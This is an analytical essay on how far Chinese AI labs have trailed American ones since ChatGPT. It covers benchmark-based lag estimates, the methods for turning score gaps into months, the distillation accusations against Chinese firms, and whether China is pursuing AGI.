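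Chinese developers were less capable than the number of their models suggests. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports in *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* that many of these models borrowed from open-weight American ones, especially Meta's Llama series. MERICS also blames heavy regulation for China's late start. The government did not let companies release the first eight approved models to the public until August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out.

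Regulation explains why Ernie Bot's general release came months after its presentation, but it is a weaker explanation for why Baidu had no such product in 2022, since China wrote most of its rules for public chatbots after ChatGPT appeared. Like Google, Baidu had a profitable search engine and a large language model, which it had described in December 2021 as having 260 billion parameters. It did not turn the model into a popular chatbot until OpenAI had shown that there was a market. If OpenAI had held back, a Chinese company would have been unlikely to take its place, because Character.AI was already open to the public and Google and Anthropic had chatbots ready to release.

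### If OpenAI had waited

The employees who wanted to wait for GPT-4 could easily have won the argument. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the launch would have come about three and a half months later, or perhaps six if the team had used the time to polish it. Google might have released LaMDA first. A popular chatbot would then have appeared three to nine months later than ChatGPT did. Since GPT-4 was a much better model, it might have caused even more excitement.

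OpenAI also nearly dropped the general chatbot. If it had, the delay is harder to estimate, because the companies that could have released one instead were holding back for different reasons. Google had kept its chatbots back for almost three years, and Galactica's failure had just given cautious managers another example of a release going wrong. Anthropic did not want to go first. Hundreds of businesses could have built something like ChatGPT on the models OpenAI was selling, but none had produced a comparable success in almost a year. These facts suggest the wait could have lasted two years.

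There are also good reasons to expect a shorter one. Only one company had to release a chatbot while the others held back, and Google's engineers were leaving for start-ups that were keener to release products. Character.AI was growing and could have added a general assistant. Anthropic would eventually have needed revenue, particularly after the collapse that November of FTX, the exchange that had provided most of the money in its last funding round. A reasonable range is six months to two years, with about a year most likely.

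The investment boom might have come later than the chatbot. Microsoft would probably still have invested in OpenAI within six months of when it did, since the negotiations were well advanced. Businesses would have noticed GPT-4 even without a chatbot, and some investors would have followed. But Google changed course because a rival had suddenly won millions of users, and a cautious launch like Google's demonstrations in August 2022 would not have had that effect. If the first chatbots had come out one at a time, with restrictions, investors might have taken a year or more to notice the demand. So the boom would have come three months to a year late if OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, and perhaps one to three years late if it had abandoned the chatbot.

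OpenAI would have finished GPT-4 at about the same time in either case, because it had started work on the model before anyone knew that ChatGPT would succeed. A later boom would have delayed the more expensive models that followed GPT-4.

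## How far Chinese labs have been behind since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chinese developers took 14 months to build a model that beat it. Epoch AI calculates that between 2023 and the end of 2025 the best Chinese models were on average seven months behind the best American ones, and never less than four. Estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months. All these figures measure how quickly Chinese labs could follow American ones, and are weak evidence of whether Chinese labs could have led.

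### From Llama to DeepSeek

Meta released Llama, which many Chinese chatbots borrowed from, in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July. A start-up could retrain Meta's finished model on Chinese text, or copy its design and train new parameters from scratch. 01.AI, a Beijing company, copied Llama's design to build Yi-34B, which came out in November 2023. DeepSeek's first general language model, released the same month, also largely followed Llama's design.

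Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into one score. Yi-34B scored 117, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind the early ChatGPT, while GPT-4 scored 126. Yi-34B was a good result for a small company, since it took only about one thirty-fourth as much computing to train as GPT-4, but it came out a year after ChatGPT.

Chinese labs caught up quickly in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released that September, scored 129, level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. But a week before Qwen2.5 came out, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which scored 135. It was the first well-known reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of steps before answering. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

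DeepSeek released its V3 model in the last week of 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, scored the model at 94.1 points and GPT-4o at 95.5. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, and that the full version of o1 scored 79.2. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 led by 75.7 per cent to 71.5.

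On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139, above the four-month-old o1-preview but slightly below the full o1, which had come out the month before and scored 142. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and puts R1 130 days behind, which is the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

Anyone could download R1, and its chatbot showed its full reasoning, while OpenAI kept its own models' reasoning hidden. The app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and Nvidia's share price fell by almost 20 per cent, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025).

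Other Chinese labs were also building reasoning models. Alibaba released a preview of one in November 2024, eleven weeks after o1-preview, and Moonshot presented one on the same day as R1. If DeepSeek had failed, another Chinese lab would probably have had a comparable model within a few months, but it might not have released its weights. After R1, Baidu stopped keeping its models closed and cited DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open-weight releases since 2023. None of the four from 2023 is Chinese, but eight of the nine after R1 are.

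### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the alarm about R1 came from a reported training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek had given that figure for V3. It multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so the figure is the rental cost of one final training run. It leaves out:

- the research and test runs that came before, as DeepSeek itself stated;
- salaries, and the price of buying the chips;
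- the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000;
- the cost of any data that DeepSeek took from American models, an omission that American security agencies criticised in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

If all the computing behind V3 was 2.2 times that of its final training run, the ratio Cottier and colleagues give as typical, it would have cost about $12 million. The true ratio may well be higher, since Epoch AI reports that two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computing power for experiments than for final runs.

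V3 was still cheap to train. Stanford's comparable rental estimate for GPT-4 is $78 million, about 14 times as much, and V3 was the better model. V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's computing and was trained on newer chips. But GPT-4 was almost two years old by then, and everyone's costs had fallen. The fairer comparison is between R1 and o1. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about ten times as much computing as R1, based on an assumption about which model OpenAI started from.

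### Kimi, DeepSeek V4 and another alarm

The lag grew again after R1. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by December no Chinese model had passed it on Epoch AI's index. In November, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the best Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American ones. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.5, came out in January 2026 and scored slightly higher than o3, which was by then nine months old.

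DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. CAISI (2026) judged V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated that it was about eight months behind leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5 from August 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was about as good as American models that were two months old.

On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4. In one popular comparison of web page design, software developers preferred it to every American model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The newsletter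 writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, and noted that its early score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

The second view has held up better. Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved K3, on 4 November, when it was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which now scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's main index, a widely used ranking, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese labs are finding it harder to rent American chips and to learn from American models. But Chinese labs have recovered from several such setbacks.

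### Turning a score into months

Tests produce scores, so estimating a lag in months requires converting a gap in scores into time. For example, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used early results to estimate Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index at 155.5. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released 37 days before Kimi K3, scored 160. There are several ways to convert that 4.5-point gap into months.

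The most common is to look back for the date when American models had K3's score. It fell between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. K3 came out on 16 July:

5 February to 16 July = 161 days ≈ 5.3 months

5 March to 16 July = 133 days ≈ 4.4 months

The longer figure counts from the last American model that K3 matched, and the shorter one from the first that was still ahead of it. Epoch AI's published figures fit the first approach, and Raschka uses the second. When American models improve in large jumps, the choice can change the estimated gap by months.

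Another way to measure the gap is to draw one smooth line through the scores of the best American models and another through those of the best Chinese models, then measure how far apart in time the lines are. Using this method, scaling01 estimates that Chinese models are 6.1 months behind. The estimate depends less on the date of any one release, but a real change of pace takes longer to show up in it.

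The crudest way is to divide the gap by the speed of progress. OpenAI's models were gaining 14.3 points a year on this index and Anthropic's 25:

4.5 ÷ 14.3 × 12 ≈ 3.8 months

4.5 ÷ 25 × 12 ≈ 2.2 months

Estimates of the lag based on this one score range from about two months to six, before allowing for error in the score itself. scaling01's 90 per cent range for K3 was 153.9 to 158.2. By Epoch AI's scores, the bottom of that range was about the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top was the level of GPT-5.5, from late April 2026. The lag could therefore have been from just under three months to just over seven.

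All these methods measure past lags. The forward-looking lag, the time Chinese labs will need to match what American labs have today, can be longer. Anthropic gave selected customers access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. scaling01 calculated that if the Chinese trend continued, a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, 11 months later, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

### Why the estimates disagree

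The choice of tests matters even more than the arithmetic. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of that index comes from short programming tasks and agentic tasks, which Moonshot had concentrated on. scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. Epoch AI's index instead estimates how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

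Public tests probably understate how far Chinese labs are behind, because developers can practise on them and questions leak into training text. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 show the same pattern. V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics contests, while GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, scored 96 to 100 per cent. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

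CAISI combined its tests with a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then rescaled ability so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times better. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time, which is a large difference for eight months.

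CAISI's estimate deserves at least as much weight as DeepSeek's. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in showing that America is ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

Hacking is another area where Chinese models do worse than their general scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an estimate from October 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, was six to seven months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

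*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates what such a lag means in practice. The testers asked models to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got those results.

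Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the best American and Chinese models had scores only 2.7 per cent apart. A percentage gap between scores is a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time or ability, because it depends on where the scale starts. For example, Artificial Analysis publishes two indexes that include both Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi, the Chinese model, is 8 per cent behind on the index that Raschka uses for comparisons over time (337 points to 368) and 28 per cent behind on the other (47 to 65).

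Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that China's open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long a person would take. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Epoch AI had already found nearly the same lag.

| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Lag |
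|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Chinese and American models | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Stanford's AI Index | Best Chinese and American models | 2026 | No time given; scores 2.7% apart |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
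| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 and closed models | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 2026 | About 3 months |

Open-weight models are a fair stand-in for Chinese ones because nearly all the best Chinese models have been open and the best American ones closed. A model's measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, and is shortest on the day of release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the models ahead of it had changed.

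None of the estimates includes unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before any customer. American labs also seem to spend longer on safety tests, and scaling01 thinks this could mean their lead is another month longer than the estimates show. Allowing for all this, a reasonable estimate of the overall lag in 2026 is four to eight months. Chinese models are closer on familiar programming tasks and further behind on unfamiliar ones.

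### Research and open models

Chinese labs learned from American ones mainly by reading published research, building on open models and training on the outputs of closed ones. OpenAI and Google developed the transformer-based language model, the scaling laws and the reasoning model, and Chinese labs used all of them. OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, but competitors learned from its existence that the approach worked. Several labs followed within months, some with much less computing power.

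American labs can also use what Chinese labs publish. DeepSeek published a way to run a model with less memory and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power. It described the reinforcement learning method in early 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Because American companies can copy Chinese ideas just as easily, *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that copying research helps the Chinese side enough to make up for its shortage of computing power.

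Dependence on open American models was greatest in 2023 and has since mostly disappeared. Llama's share of new models built on existing ones fell from about 40 per cent in late 2023 to around 10 per cent in March 2026, according to Technically. Qwen became the usual choice, and American companies now build on Qwen too. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on it because it was fast and cheap.

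### Distillation

The dispute over distillation is more serious. Strictly, distilling a model means training a smaller one to reproduce the probabilities that the larger one gives to each possible next word. Outsiders usually cannot see those probabilities, so the Chinese labs would have collected the model's written answers, along with its reasoning where possible, and trained on them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused the same three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably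 with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and described middlemen who disguised where requests came from and teams that shared premium subscriptions.

China had already rejected similar charges in July as American "hegemonism", according to Benin Web TV (2026). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans. American labs do routinely distil their own models, and the three agencies agree that the technique is legitimate in itself. The complaint is that the Chinese companies broke the terms of use and evaded bans on access from China. DeepSeek's researchers have said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though V3's training text came from the web and would have included some output from those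 models. No court has ruled on the accusations.

There is fairly strong evidence of large-scale distillation, because Anthropic can see its own traffic, but it is much harder to tell how much it helped. *Keeping up with the GPTs* looks at cases where developers published their results. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each word, into smaller Qwen models. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, close to R1's 79.8, but a model with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. An American research group beat other open models of the same size with a sixth of the training text, partly through distillation. About 4 billion tokens may be enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

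From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab do what would otherwise take several times as much computing power. Leading American companies have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese labs, so if distillation multiplied the Chinese labs' effective computing power by four, the American companies would still have 2.5 times as much. A distilled model may also do well mainly on the skills its makers chose to copy. A lab that wants a good reasoning model still has to build its own system for reinforcement learning, because training on examples of good answers isn't enough.

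The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy therefore looks exaggerated. Distillation doesn't explain how Moonshot could train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which takes engineering skill that nobody can extract from a chatbot. thezvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this is far from a full explanation. Still, if distillation saved Chinese labs even a few months on each model, it would account for a good part of the difference between their actual lag and the lag you would expect from their chips.

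### Could Chinese labs have led?

Every model that led Epoch AI's index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, and American models are still ahead in December 2026. Chinese labs have repeatedly reached a level within a year of another lab reaching it, but there is little evidence of how long they would take to reach a level that no lab had reached before.

A company that follows another avoids most of the risk of being wrong. OpenAI had to decide whether to spend tens of millions of dollars on GPT-4 before anyone knew how good it would be. The Chinese companies that matched it in 2024 already knew that the spending would produce a useful product and roughly how large a model they needed, and they could check their progress against GPT-4. Even with this help, they took 14 months, so there is little reason to think they would have built GPT-4 by themselves in 2024.

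Reasoning models are the best evidence that Chinese labs could have made major advances without an American lab making them first. DeepSeek was already applying reinforcement learning to mathematics before OpenAI released o1-preview, and Alibaba had a reasoning model eleven weeks after that release. If OpenAI had never built o1, a Chinese lab might well have produced a similar model by late 2025 or 2026, though Google might have done so sooner. DeepSeek would still have started from a kind of language model that American labs had developed.

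Chinese labs are much more capable now than in 2022, so one of them would be more likely to take over if American labs stopped. The forward-looking lag is the better guide to that. If every American lab had stopped after Mythos Preview in April 2026, Chinese labs would have reached the same level about 11 months later on their existing trend. A year or two seems more likely, because they would probably have slowed without newer American models to learn from. If only one American company had stopped, China would have mattered much less, because the other American companies were so close. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its rival to Anthropic's Fable 5, only 30 days after Fable 5 came out.

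### Is China racing to AGI?

The short lag has made it more urgent to know what Chinese labs and their government want. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who rejects talk of a race, thinks Americans are projecting their own ambitions onto China. Recent policy partly supports his view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. The government has also so far let Chinese companies give away their best models, which it would have good reason to stop if it expected AGI to decide the balance of power.

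Critics reply that the companies openly say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng has described it as DeepSeek's goal since the company began. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told its cloud computing conference in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that the company was aiming for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Alibaba had already announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Chinese labs also behave like competitors at the frontier. They train models with trillions of parameters, rent chips abroad when they cannot buy them, and try to match each American release as soon as they can. *Keeping up with the GPTs* points to signs in China's latest five-year plan that the government is moving in the same direction.

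As in the earlier years, both sides can be largely right, but Chinese companies have now joined the academics who are working on AGI. The companies talk about it much as OpenAI did in 2019, though such statements are partly advertising in any country. There is less evidence that the Communist Party shares the goal, and very little that it expects AGI to give one country permanent dominance. American officials think the Party knows about the distillation campaigns, but that doesn't mean it directs them.

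Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. Many Chinese companies compete mainly on price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with the most similar American model and found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven tests, by up to 53 per cent. Offering cheap, open models is a sensible strategy for a company that is behind, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if it were ahead. Alibaba has already kept some of its largest models closed, including Qwen 4.
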